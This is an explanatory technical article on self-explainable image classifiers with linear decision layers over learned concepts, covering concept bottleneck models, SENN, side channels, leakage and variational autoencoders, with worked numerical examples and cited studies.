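# Self-explainable image classifiers with linear decision layers over learned concepts, and their performance with little training data

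## What a self-explainable classifier with a linear decision layer is

A self-explainable image classifier is a neural network that computes its answer from a small set of hidden variables, which its designers also offer as the explanation. Each variable, or *concept*, should stand for something a person can recognise, such as stripes or hooves. When the last step is a *linear decision layer*, each class score is a weighted sum of the concept scores, so a user can see how much each concept raised or lowered that score. Researchers call self-explainable models ante-hoc because the explanation is built into the design, whereas post-hoc methods explain a network that has already been trained.

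*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea of classifying images by their attributes to 2009 systems that identified faces and animals. End-to-end neural networks, which predict the label directly from pixels, soon became more accurate than those systems. From about 2018, researchers revived attribute-based classification inside deep networks, partly to make the networks easier to inspect.

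### From photograph to class score

The classifier has three parts. The *backbone*, a large network such as ResNet-18, turns the image into a list of features. The *concept encoder* turns the features into concept scores, and the linear decision layer turns the concept scores into class scores.

Take a colour photograph of a zebra, 224 pixels wide and 224 high. It enters the network as 150,528 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. ResNet-18 condenses them into 512 features, none of which has a name. In a toy model with three concepts, the encoder then computes 0.9 for stripes, 0.2 for water and 0.7 for hooves. The decision layer holds one weight for every pair of class and concept, plus a constant for each class, the bias:

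class score = bias + sum over all concepts of (weight × concept score)

With only two classes, zebra and horse, the arithmetic fits in a small table.

| | Concept score | Zebra weight | Contribution to zebra | Horse weight | Contribution to horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | −1.5 | −1.35 |
| Water | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Hooves | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
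| Bias | | | −0.50 | | 0.00 |
| **Class score** | | | **1.45** | | **−0.90** |

The softmax function converts the two scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. For zebra, this gives 4.26 / (4.26 + 0.41), or about 0.91. A user would see that the classifier chose zebra mainly because of the stripes (+1.80), with some support from the hooves (+0.35) and slight evidence against it from the water (−0.20).

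In the horse column, hooves contribute 0.35, the same as for zebra, so they did not affect the choice between the two classes. Zebra leads by 2.35 points because stripes put it 3.15 ahead, and water and the bias together reduce that lead by 0.80. The user can also work out how a different concept score would change the prediction. If the stripes score were 0.1 and everything else stayed the same, zebra would drop to −0.15, horse would rise to 0.30, and the classifier would predict "horse" with a probability of about 0.61.

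In this example the *relevance weights* are fixed, so the weight for stripes is 2.0 for every image. In the Self-Explaining Neural Network (SENN), a 2018 design, another network computes the weights for each image, so a weight of 2.0 would apply only to this photograph. *Inducing Semantic Grouping of Latent Concepts for Explanations* (Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, 2021) builds on SENN and uses ResNet-18 as the backbone.

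Three concepts are easy to take in, but a classifier for 200 bird species with 112 concepts has 22,400 weights, too many to take in at a glance. *Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020) cites the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton's remark that a linear model with very many inputs is no easier to interpret than a compact neural network, while a sparse one, with few non-zero weights, is easier. A linear last layer therefore helps a reader only if a few concepts account for most of each score.

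### The argument for building the explanation in

The usual alternative is to train an ordinary network and explain it afterwards. Many such methods produce a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that mattered most. Suppose the map for the zebra photograph highlights the grass. The network may have classified the animal by its surroundings, or it may have used the stripes and the map is wrong. When an explanation looks incorrect, the user may be unable to tell whether the model or the explainer is at fault, which Sarkar and colleagues call a problem of ownership.

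The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that a post-hoc explanation, which comes from outside the model, cannot match the model everywhere. If it did, it could replace the model. An explainer that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user does not know which cases those are. Even when its predictions match the model's, it may be using quite different features. Anyone looking for an error also has "two models rather than one" to troubleshoot. A lecture in the University of Cambridge's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats the point and adds that post-hoc methods often disagree with one another.

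A classifier with a linear decision layer has no second model. It computed the 1.45 for zebra by adding the contributions in the zebra column. If water had contributed +1.80 to zebra, the fault would be in the classifier itself, either in the concept score or in the weight.

This argument holds only for the last step. The 0.9 for stripes comes from a backbone and a concept encoder that are as opaque as any other deep network, a limitation that the University of Cambridge lecture lists among the open problems. If the "stripes" score actually rises with dry grass, the sum is still exact but the explanation is misleading. The explanation therefore needs evidence that each concept's name matches what its score measures.

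### Concept bottleneck models and the price of their labels

The most direct way to make a learned concept match its name is to train it on human labels, as the original *concept bottleneck model* does. Koh and colleagues use training examples that each consist of an image, a list of concept labels and a class. A concept encoder *g* maps the image *x* to predicted concepts, and a label predictor *f* maps those concepts to a class, so the whole model is *f*(*g*(*x*)). The concepts are called a bottleneck because *f* receives no other input.

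They compared three ways of fitting the two functions. In independent training, *f* learns from the true concept labels and *g* learns separately to predict them. Sequential training fits *g* first, then fits *f* to the concepts that *g* predicts, including the mistaken ones. Joint training minimises the class error and the concept error together, with a constant weight on the concept error. As that weight gets smaller, the model approaches an ordinary network with a narrow middle layer.

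One test task was to identify the bird species in the 11,788 photographs of the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), using 112 attributes such as wing colour as concepts. Here *f* was a single linear layer. The joint model misclassified 19.9% of test birds, compared with 17.5% for a standard network, and got about 3% of concept labels wrong. The other task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. Here *f* was a small three-layer network, so a concept bottleneck model does not need a linear decision layer. The model's typical error on a four-level scale was 0.418, slightly better than the standard network's 0.441.

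The bottleneck also lets a user correct the model. When Koh and colleagues replaced two predicted X-ray concepts with their true values, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When they used a linear predictor instead of the three-layer one, accuracy before any correction stayed about the same, but corrections helped less, and they could not say why.

The method requires concept labels for the training images, which Koh and colleagues name as its drawback. CUB has labels for 312 attributes per photograph, almost 3.7 million judgements in total. These labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows have black wings in the data, all crows count as black-winged. For knee X-rays, the annotators have to be radiologists. Concept labels can reduce the number of images needed. The sequential X-ray model needed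 only about 25% of the data to match the standard network, but each of those X-rays came with ten expert gradings.

### Concepts without labels

Researchers let a network learn its own concepts mainly because annotating them is expensive. Without annotations, another training signal must shape the concepts. Sarkar and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct an image from its latent variables, together with tasks whose labels need no human annotation, such as predicting the angle by which an image has been rotated.

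Such training produces numbered, unnamed variables, such as concept 17. To show a person what concept 17 stands for, researchers run the training images through the concept encoder and display the few that score highest for it. If these are a zebra, a tiger and a striped shirt, the viewer will probably say "stripes". If all of them are zebras on dry grass, the viewer cannot tell whether the concept stands for stripes, grass or zebras. If it stands for zebras, using it to explain why an image was classified as a zebra only restates the class. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, that someone still has to name the discovered concepts by hand, and that some may have no sensible name. This labelling happens after training instead of before it and takes much less work.

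The network also may not learn the concepts an expert would choose. Koh and colleagues trained a SENN on the knee X-rays and tried to recover the ten clinical concepts from it with a linear model. The average error was 0.68, the same as for an ordinary network, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models trained on the concept labels. This result comes from a single dataset.

### CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and AwA2

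Sarkar and colleagues tested their classifiers on three public datasets.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image size in pixels | 32 × 32 | 32 × 32 | varies; usually resized to 224 × 224 |
| Classes | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| Images in total | 60,000 | 60,000 | 37,322 |
| Training images per class | 5,000 | 500 | about 450 on average in a recent split |
| Attributes | none | none | 85 per class |

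Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes both CIFAR collections, which hold small colour pictures of everyday things, including aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 and orchids and lawn-mowers in CIFAR-100. The classes of CIFAR-100 also fall into 20 broader groups, such as "large carnivores". Neither collection has attribute labels, so there is no reference list for checking learned concepts. Each picture has only 1,024 pixels, which also makes it harder for a viewer to name a concept from its top images.

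Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) consists of photographs from public sources such as Flickr. *Zero-Shot Learning (2017)*, which introduced the dataset, reports an average of 746 images per class, from 100 for the mole to 1,645 for the horse. The dataset was meant for recognising animals absent from training, so its official splits use 40 classes for training and validation and 10 others for testing. A classifier with one set of weights per class needs training examples of every class, so researchers who train one divide the images instead. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses 22,393 images for training, 7,464 for validation and 7,465 for testing.

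The 85 attributes are an imperfect reference for testing concepts because they describe classes rather than individual photographs. According to ISTA (2017), the Austrian research institute that hosts the dataset, the table of animals and attributes goes back to cognitive science papers of 1991 and 2006. The photographs date from 2016, so the people who filled in the table had never seen them. In *VL-Taboo*, Vogel, Shvetsova and colleagues (2022) observe that the class "rabbit" is listed as black, white, brown and gray. A single rabbit usually has one or two colours, so a concept encoder that correctly found no white on a black rabbit would be scored as wrong on that attribute. Other attributes, such as "fierce" and "solitary", may not be visible in a photograph.

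A more serious consequence is that a network can score perfectly on the attributes without detecting any of them. It only has to identify the animal, which determines all 85 values. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined this shortcut on the bird photographs, where the majority vote had also produced one list per species. The species lists matched the original labels of individual photographs on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, so concept accuracy far above that must come partly from cues to the species.

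They also located the image patch behind each concept score. After training on species-level labels, the strongest response for concepts about the bird's body fell near the body in 18% of cases, compared with 46% after training on labels for each photograph. The model trained on species-level labels had been using the head, which is highly distinctive of the species, to predict concepts about other parts. AwA2 has no labels for individual photographs, so nobody can run the same comparison on it without new annotation, but a model trained on it could use the same shortcut. High attribute accuracy on AwA2 is therefore weak evidence that a concept score measures what the concept's name describes. Tests that correct the predicted attributes have a similar flaw, since the listed values nearly identify the animal.

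### Three meanings of "low data"

A classifier that does well with "low data" may need few images, few class labels or few concept labels, and success at one of these is little evidence of success at the others.

*Few images* means training on a small part of the dataset. Sarkar and colleagues wrote that their method "works nicely in a low data regime", and they tested it using between 10% and 100% of the training samples from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Ten percent of CIFAR-10 is about 500 images per class, as many as the full CIFAR-100 training set has, while 10% of CIFAR-100 is about 50 per class.

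*Few class labels* means that a dataset has many images, but most of them are unlabeled. An autoencoder or a rotation task can also use the unlabeled images, because neither needs class labels. Cutting a dataset to 10% of its samples does not test this ability, because it removes the images along with their labels.

Having *few concept labels* is a difficulty for concept bottleneck models. Lee and colleagues mention semi-supervised training, which mixes labelled and unlabelled examples, as one response. A model that discovers its own concepts needs no concept labels, even when it trains on 50,000 class-labelled images. The shortage hardly arises on AwA2, because the whole attribute table has 4,250 entries.

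Pretraining makes it harder to count the images a classifier has learned from. Many backbones are pretrained on a subset of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and about 1,000 images in each, and ISTA warns that these classes partly overlap with those of AwA2. Both include the leopard, so a classifier that learns leopards from 20 AwA2 images may have a backbone already trained on hundreds of other leopard images.

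## Formal analysis: what a linear layer over concepts does and does not explain

A weighted sum describes the last step of a classifier exactly, but the resulting explanations can still be uninformative. Formal work on this problem often starts from SENN. Its designers extended a plain linear model and specified the conditions under which people can still interpret it.

### From a linear model to SENN

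Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from linear regression:

f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ + θ₀

A person can interpret this model because each input is a measurement with a known meaning, each weight gives the size and direction of that input's effect, and the model adds the effects together, so none depends on the values of the other inputs.

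A linear model with fixed weights is too weak for photographs, so its designers let the weights depend on the input. Without the constant term, the model becomes f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx, which multiplies each entry of x by its weight and adds the results. A deep network computes the weights θ(x). Marcinkevičs and Vogt note that this resembles the varying-coefficient model, an older statistical tool in which weights change smoothly with chosen variables. If nothing restricts θ, the model is nearly as powerful as any deep network and, as its designers say, no more interpretable.

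The next change replaces the pixels with the k scores of a concept encoder h, and the model becomes

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

The explanation of a prediction is the list of concept scores together with their weights for the predicted class.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also allow other ways of combining the contributions zᵢ = θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x). The aggregation function g must be additively separable, so that no contribution changes the effect of another, and it must never fall when a contribution rises (∂g/∂zᵢ ≥ 0). A plain sum meets both conditions, as does a sum with positive coefficients, whereas a product such as z₁z₂ does not. The definition also requires a small k, interpretable concepts and stable weights. Stability means that around every image x₀ there is a neighbourhood, and a constant L, for which

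‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

Near x₀, then, the weights can change only in proportion to the change in the concepts.

"Interpretable" has no formula. In its place the designers offer three wishes for learned concepts. *Fidelity* means that the concepts keep the relevant information in the image, *diversity* that a few non-overlapping concepts describe each image, and *grounding* that a person can understand each concept immediately. They pursue fidelity by training h as an autoencoder, diversity through sparsity, and grounding by displaying the training images that score highest for each concept. The full loss is

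L_y(f(x), y) + λ L_θ(f) + ξ L_h(x, x̂)

Here L_y is the classification error, L_h measures how much the reconstruction x̂ differs from the image x, and L_θ is a robustness term that encourages stable weights. The constants λ and ξ set the strength of the penalties. Grounding has no term in the loss, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call it the more subjective part.

### What the robustness term prevents

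Suppose a SENN has a single concept whose score is 1 for every image, and its weight θ(x) is the output F(x) of any black-box network. Then f(x) = F(x) × 1, which is formally a weighted sum of concepts. The explanation for the zebra photograph would be that concept 1, present at strength 1, contributed 1.45. The explanation for a photograph of a lorry would differ only in the amount contributed.

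The robustness term compares two rates of change:

L_θ(f) = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₓʰ(x)‖

The gradient ∇ₓf lists how the class score responds to a small change in each pixel. The Jacobian Jₓʰ lists how each concept score responds, so θ(x)ᵀJₓʰ is the response the class score would have if the weights stood still. By the product rule,

∇ₓf = Σ θᵢ∇hᵢ + Σ hᵢ∇θᵢ

The sum Σ θᵢ∇hᵢ is θ(x)ᵀJₓʰ. Subtracting it leaves ‖Σ hᵢ∇θᵢ‖, the part of the response that comes from moving weights.

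With a constant concept, the Jacobian is zero and the penalty equals ‖∇F(x)‖, the black box's entire sensitivity to the pixels, which is zero only where F is flat. The formal stability condition is stricter. Since h never changes, θ may not change within the neighbourhood either. However, training uses the softer penalty and evaluates it at training images, so a network whose output is almost flat around each training image and rises steeply in between incurs only a small penalty.

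The robustness penalty also misses the reverse case, where the weight is fixed at 1 and the concept itself equals F(x). The penalty is zero because the weights are constant, but the concept encoder now contains the black box. The reconstruction penalty makes this harder, because the concepts must retain enough of the image to reconstruct it, but does not rule it out. One concept out of ten could hold the class score while the other nine hold the image.

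Contributions can also cancel. If two concepts have the same score h(x) and weights 1 + G(x) and 1 − G(x), the class score is 2h(x) whatever G is, and the robustness penalty is zero because h∇G and −h∇G sum to zero. G could be 5 for one photograph and −5 for an almost identical one, so the first concept would count strongly for the class in one and strongly against it in the other. Sparsity discourages such duplicates, but the robustness penalty does not.

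*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives a more general reason for restricting the model. It proves that gradient explanations are uninformative for arbitrary differentiable functions but become informative when the functions have low gradients and low curvature. The theorem concerns explanations of models that are already trained, but SENN's weights are supposed to act as the same kind of local slope, so they also describe neighbouring images only if the model's slope changes slowly.

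In SENN, most of the computation also goes into producing the weights, θ. For CIFAR-10, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used a concept encoder with two convolutional layers, of 10 and 20 channels, while the network that computes θ had five, with up to 512 channels. The explanation shows the weights but not how the larger network computed them.

### One rule for all images, or one rule per image

Because its weights are fixed, the linear layer applies the same rule to every image. In the zebra classifier, water counts against "zebra" with a weight of −1.0 in every photograph, and an expert can check that weight before anyone uses the model. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls such a weight the concept's global importance, and calls the concept's influence on a single prediction its local importance.

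Weights computed per image give only local rules. Suppose two photographs have the same concept scores, with 0.9 for stripes, 0.2 for water and 0.7 for hooves. A model with fixed weights must put both in the same class, but SENN may classify one as a zebra and the other as a horse, because the network that computes θ takes the whole image as input. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) lists SENN both among models with a simple linear map and among mixtures of linear models, so the word "linear" alone does not establish whether a model applies the same rule to every image.

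In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) examined the weight of "brown underparts" for the crested auklet, a seabird. In a model with per-image weights, this weight varied continuously around zero across the test images. Nobody can inspect a separate rule for every possible image. Their alternative learns a small set of linear rules, called experts, and a selector network picks among them. With two experts, the same weight took only two values.

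De Santis and colleagues also proved that enough linear experts can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. For M linear experts over n concepts, their bound on the error is proportional to M^(−2/n), so halving the bound takes 2^(n/2) times as many experts. This is 32 times as many for 10 concepts and about six trillion times as many for the 85 attributes of AwA2. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, and in their experiments they used between one and five experts.

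The researchers acknowledge that the selector remains a black box. Extra experts helped particularly when the researchers removed some concepts from AwA2 and CUB. The selector takes the image itself as input, so its choice of rule can supply information that the remaining concepts lack.

### When accuracy comes from outside the concepts

A side channel is any route from image to class that bypasses the concept scores. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, separate two properties that a linear layer makes easy to confuse. A model is *functionally interpretable* if a person can follow the step from its hidden variables to the class, and *representation interpretable* if those variables themselves have a known meaning. For example, a linear layer could give every concept a weight of zero and rely on one extra neuron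 that already contains the class. A user could follow the sum but would learn only that this neuron determined the class.

They describe all such models with one formula. With concepts c, a side channel z and a class y,

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) p(z | x) p(y | c, z)

where the sum runs over all values of c and z. To switch the side channel off, they replace p(z | x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every image. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images whose predicted class stays the same. A score near 1 means that the concepts alone nearly always lead to the same answer.

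Debot and Marra count weights computed for each image as part of the side channel in a related model that combines labelled and unlabelled concepts. One could apply the same test to SENN by replacing θ(x) with its average over the training images and counting how many predictions change. They also count unlabelled concepts as side channel, since nobody has aligned them with a human meaning. By that standard, a SENN that discovers all its concepts has no interpretable variables, which is harsh on concepts that people could later recognise and name.

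A model can come to rely on its side channel because the concept set is incomplete, but also because the final layer is linear. Suppose the class is 1 when exactly one of two binary concepts, c₁ and c₂, is present, and 0 otherwise. The concepts fully determine the class, but no weighted sum of them separates the two classes. If the side channel encodes "c₁ without c₂" and "c₂ without c₁", the linear layer only has to add these two signals. The concepts are then combined before the linear layer, so its weights don't show a step that a user might want to see.

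Debot and Marra found this behaviour in experiments. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, with the digits' identities as the concepts, models with simple predictors were accurate only when they depended on the side channel. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, a linear model predicting traits such as "young" put many of its largest weights on unnamed side-channel neurons. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the two modes shifted weight towards concepts such as grey hair and lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%, so much of that model's reliance on unnamed neurons had added almost no accuracy.

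### Different concepts, same predictions

Even without a side channel, the linear form does not determine the concepts. Write the class scores as Wh, where W is the table of weights and h the list of concept scores. For any invertible matrix A,

Wh = (WA⁻¹)(Ah)

because A⁻¹A changes nothing. The new concepts Ah, with the new weights WA⁻¹, produce exactly the same class scores for every image.

In the zebra example, leave out water and the bias, and let A replace stripes and hooves with their sum and their difference.

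| Concept | Score | Zebra weight | Contribution to zebra | Horse weight | Contribution to horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | −1.5 | −1.35 |
| Hooves | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| **Total** | | | **2.15** | | **−1.00** |
| Stripes + hooves | 1.6 | 1.25 | 2.00 | −0.5 | −0.80 |
| Stripes − hooves | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −1.0 | −0.20 |
| **Total** | | | **2.15** | | **−1.00** |

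Hooves make no difference to the choice between zebra and horse when the original concepts are used, whereas both mixed concepts favour zebra and neither has an obvious name. Classification accuracy cannot show which pair of concepts is better.

Most of SENN's loss also stays the same when an invertible matrix A mixes the concepts. Weights computed per image can absorb A⁻¹ in the same way, which leaves θ(x)ᵀJₓʰ and hence the robustness term unchanged. The decoder can undo A before reconstructing the image, so the reconstruction error does not change. Only the sparsity term depends on which mixture the network uses, and the sparsest mixture need not be the one a person would name. Marcinkevičs and Vogt cite a proof that unsupervised learning cannot separate the underlying factors of data without built-in assumptions, although suitable assumptions provably identify these factors in some probabilistic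 models.

A linear decision layer can work even when the concepts are random. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, analysed a concept layer with random, untrained weights. If the backbone supplies d features and the layer has k random concepts, the expected squared error in approximating any linear classifier on those features is at most proportional to 1 − k/d, and it is zero once k reaches d. ResNet-18 supplies 512 features, so a linear layer over 512 meaningless concepts would match its ordinary last layer exactly.

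*Concept Flow Models* (2026) tested random concepts on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. A model that arranges its concepts in a hierarchy to resist this problem still reached 75%, and a flat linear layer did better. High accuracy on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful.

### Leakage

A concept can have a correct name and perfect accuracy and still carry hidden information about the class. Suppose a classifier has to tell horses from donkeys using one concept, stripes. None of the animals is striped, so the true label is always 0, and a classifier that knew only this label would get half of a balanced test set right. Suppose the encoder gives every horse a score of 0.02 and every donkey 0.08. Both round to 0, so concept accuracy is 100%. The linear layer can now set the horse score to zero and compute

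donkey score = 100 × stripes − 5

A horse scores −3 and a donkey +3, and the classifier is always right. Its explanation for each donkey is that stripes contributed 8 points.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the continuous scores ĉ add about the class y once the yes-or-no concepts c are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

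H is uncertainty in bits. In the donkey example, the uncertainty about the class is 1 bit given the true concept and 0 bits given the score, so the leakage is 1 bit, which is all the information there is about the class.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the effect with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed all fours and fives from the data and trained a network to recognise only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", both of which were false for every image. A second network then used those two scores to predict whether the digit was odd or even, and was right 69% of the time instead of the expected 50%. The scores depend on how close an image lies to the boundary of each concept, and that distance also carries some information about which other digit it is.

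Margeloiu and colleagues reported leakage in 2021 and attributed it to joint training, in which class labels help shape the concepts. Separate training does not prevent leakage, since the concept network in the digit experiment was trained without the odd-or-even task. But joint training can make it severe. Mahinpei and colleagues built a dataset with three independent concepts, where the class depended on whether at least two were present, and gave the model labels for only two of them. A classifier using only the two true concept labels can reach an AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, of at most 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two concept scores also encoded information about the third concept.

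Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would remove the leakage in the donkey example, but it does not prevent leakage in general, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can capture a good deal about the data. To measure the remaining leakage, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so that they no longer describe the images, and retrains each model. Without leakage, accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10% and 1% respectively. A widely used model that gets its concept labels from a vision-language model leaked strongly, because its last layer uses the class information in continuous scores.

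A model can have low measured leakage because it doesn't use its concepts to predict the class. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated leakage as how much more information each predicted concept carries about the class than its true value does. In a single training run, leakage was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.108 for one with probabilistic concepts, the highest of four designs. It was 0.002 for a design based on an energy function, but that design predicts the class directly from the image.

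All these measures need true concept labels, or at least labels to shuffle. If a network discovers a concept on its own, leakage is undefined until someone names the concept. People usually name a concept by looking at the images with the highest scores, but those images don't show what differences between low scores mean. They might all show stripes, while the difference between 0.02 and 0.08 decided the class in the donkey example.

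### An ordinary network already fits the definition

Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) prove in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* that the formula alone does not separate self-explainable models from others, at least under one common definition. Under that definition, a self-explainable model compares image features with a set of prototypes, which are vectors that stand for concepts, and combines the similarities in a simple way.

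A standard convolutional network such as ResNet produces a feature vector for each region of the image, averages these vectors and multiplies the average by one weight vector per class. Multiplying before averaging gives the same result, so each class score is the average dot-product similarity between the regions' feature vectors and the class's weight vector. Each weight vector therefore counts as a prototype, so a standard network already meets the definition.

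However, the built-in prototypes are poor. Boubekki and Clemmensen measured the cosine between each prototype and the images of its class, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For a ResNet-34, the cosine was 0.48 on handwritten digits, 0.46 on the STL10 photographs and 0.51 on CUB, or an angle of about 60 degrees. Training rewards a weight vector for putting its class on the right side of a boundary, which it can do while pointing well away from the images.

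Boubekki and Clemmensen then replaced the last layer with prototypes from k-means, a method that places each prototype at the centre of a cluster of images. With one prototype per class, the cosines rose to between 0.79 and 0.93. A version with several prototypes per class lost at most half a percentage point of test accuracy. They conclude that these networks are not inherently black boxes. Their theorem equally suggests that the definition is too weak, since "this image resembles the zebra prototype" only restates the class.

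SENN's definition is harder to satisfy, but only because of its least formal conditions. If the 512 features of ResNet-18 are treated as concepts and the ordinary last layer as θ, the sum is additive, and the robustness term is zero because the weights never change. The network fails the definition because 512 is not a small number of concepts and nobody can say what the features mean.

### The case for added constraints

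Defenders of these models can accept most of this, because they never claimed that linearity was enough. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced their penalties for that reason. Srivastava and colleagues respond to their own theorem by limiting how many concepts the last layer may use. It takes many random concepts to imitate a good classifier, so a model that stays accurate with about five effective concepts is better evidence that its concepts are meaningful.

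In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) call a model interpretable to a user if the user, after translating its inputs into familiar terms, reaches the same answer as the model. Nobody can check this pixel by pixel, since even 100 black-or-white pixels have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, but three yes-or-no concepts have only eight. From this definition, they prove that users can check concepts instead of pixels only if the concepts preserve the information relevant to the task, the rest of the image adds nothing once the concepts are known, and each name applies to the same images as the concept it translates.

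These conditions do not require the layer to be linear. A network that computes its weights from the whole image violates the requirement that the rest of the image add nothing. It could meet that requirement by computing the weights from the concept scores alone. In the donkey example, the name "stripes" is not a correct translation of the score that the last layer uses.

In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that not all leakage is a fault, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model with no leakage must therefore give up accuracy. He trained a model on CUB with only 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed variables. An extra loss term trained the model to predict the right class when the true concept values replaced the predicted ones. The model reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for a bottleneck model trained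 to avoid leakage, and the two predicted the concepts almost equally well. Both models have linear last layers, and they shared on average 4.3 of the five largest weights for each bird species. Without the extra loss term, the overlap was only 2.0.

This is good evidence that a model can use its named concepts sensibly while other information bypasses them. The explanation is still incomplete, because the hybrid model was right on at least a quarter of the test birds where the other model was wrong, and the five shared concepts cannot account for that difference. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial and argues that a model without leakage, given the same incomplete list of concepts, could not explain more. His extra loss term also needs the true value of every named concept during training, so a classifier that discovers its own concepts needs another source of constraints.

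## Probabilistic models: treating concepts as random variables

Probabilistic models constrain the concepts without needing concept labels. The encoder outputs a distribution for each concept instead of a single score, for example 0.9 give or take 0.3 for stripes. The designer chooses a *prior*, a distribution that the concept scores should follow. The prior limits how much information the network can store in a concept, and the spread of each distribution indicates how uncertain the score is. Most of these models build on the variational autoencoder (VAE).

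### The variational autoencoder

An ordinary autoencoder compresses an image into a few numbers, called its code, and reconstructs the image from them. Training only rewards accurate reconstruction, so it does not constrain what the values between the codes decode to. Two zebra images might have the codes 0.31 and 0.33, while 0.32 decodes to noise.

The VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, adds noise to the code. For each latent variable, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the network draws a value z from the Gaussian with these parameters. The decoder then reconstructs the image from the drawn values. Since these values differ slightly at every draw, the decoder has to map neighbouring values to similar images.

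The training objective comes from an assumption about how images arise. Nature first draws z from the prior p(z), usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and then draws an image from p(x|z), which the decoder represents. The ideal would be to maximise log p(x), called the evidence, but this requires an integral over every possible z. The encoder's distribution q(z|x) therefore serves as an approximation to the true posterior p(z|x). *Decision-Making with Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2020) splits the evidence into two parts:

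log p(x) = E_q[log p(x,z) − log q(z|x)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

E_q is the average over draws from the encoder. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, which is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. The first part can therefore never exceed log p(x), and its name is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Writing p(x,z) as p(x|z)p(z) gives the form that researchers use in training:

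ELBO = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards good reconstruction. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed spread, it is the negative squared error, up to constants. The second term penalises departures from the prior. For one Gaussian latent variable and the standard prior, the penalty is

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

With μ = 0.9 and σ = 0.3, this comes to 1.15, and it rises to 3.41 if σ shrinks to 0.03. It is zero only at μ = 0 and σ = 1, and a latent variable with those values for every image carries no information. Training therefore makes a latent variable precise only if the gain in reconstruction outweighs the penalty.

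To adjust μ and σ, training needs to know how the loss changes with each of them, which is hard to compute through a random draw. The reparameterisation trick, which *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) explains as a change of variables, moves the randomness outside the network:

z = μ + σε, where ε comes from a standard Gaussian

If ε is −0.5, then z = 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75. Raising μ by 0.01 raises z by 0.01, and raising σ by 0.01 lowers z by 0.005, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust both.

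### Gaussian concepts inside SENN

Sarkar and colleagues replaced SENN's autoencoder with a VAE. Each concept becomes a Gaussian with its own mean and spread, h(x)ᵢ = N(μᵢ, σᵢ), while the rest of SENN's formula stays the same. They wanted probabilistic concepts partly because these were easier to group by self-supervised task.

The loss they give is the same as SENN's, which has no separate term for the divergence from a prior. They may have included the divergence in the reconstruction loss, but they do not say so. Without the divergence, the loss does not reward a wide distribution, and noise in the concepts makes both reconstruction and classification harder. Training could then shrink every σ towards zero, which would turn the model back into SENN with an ordinary autoencoder.

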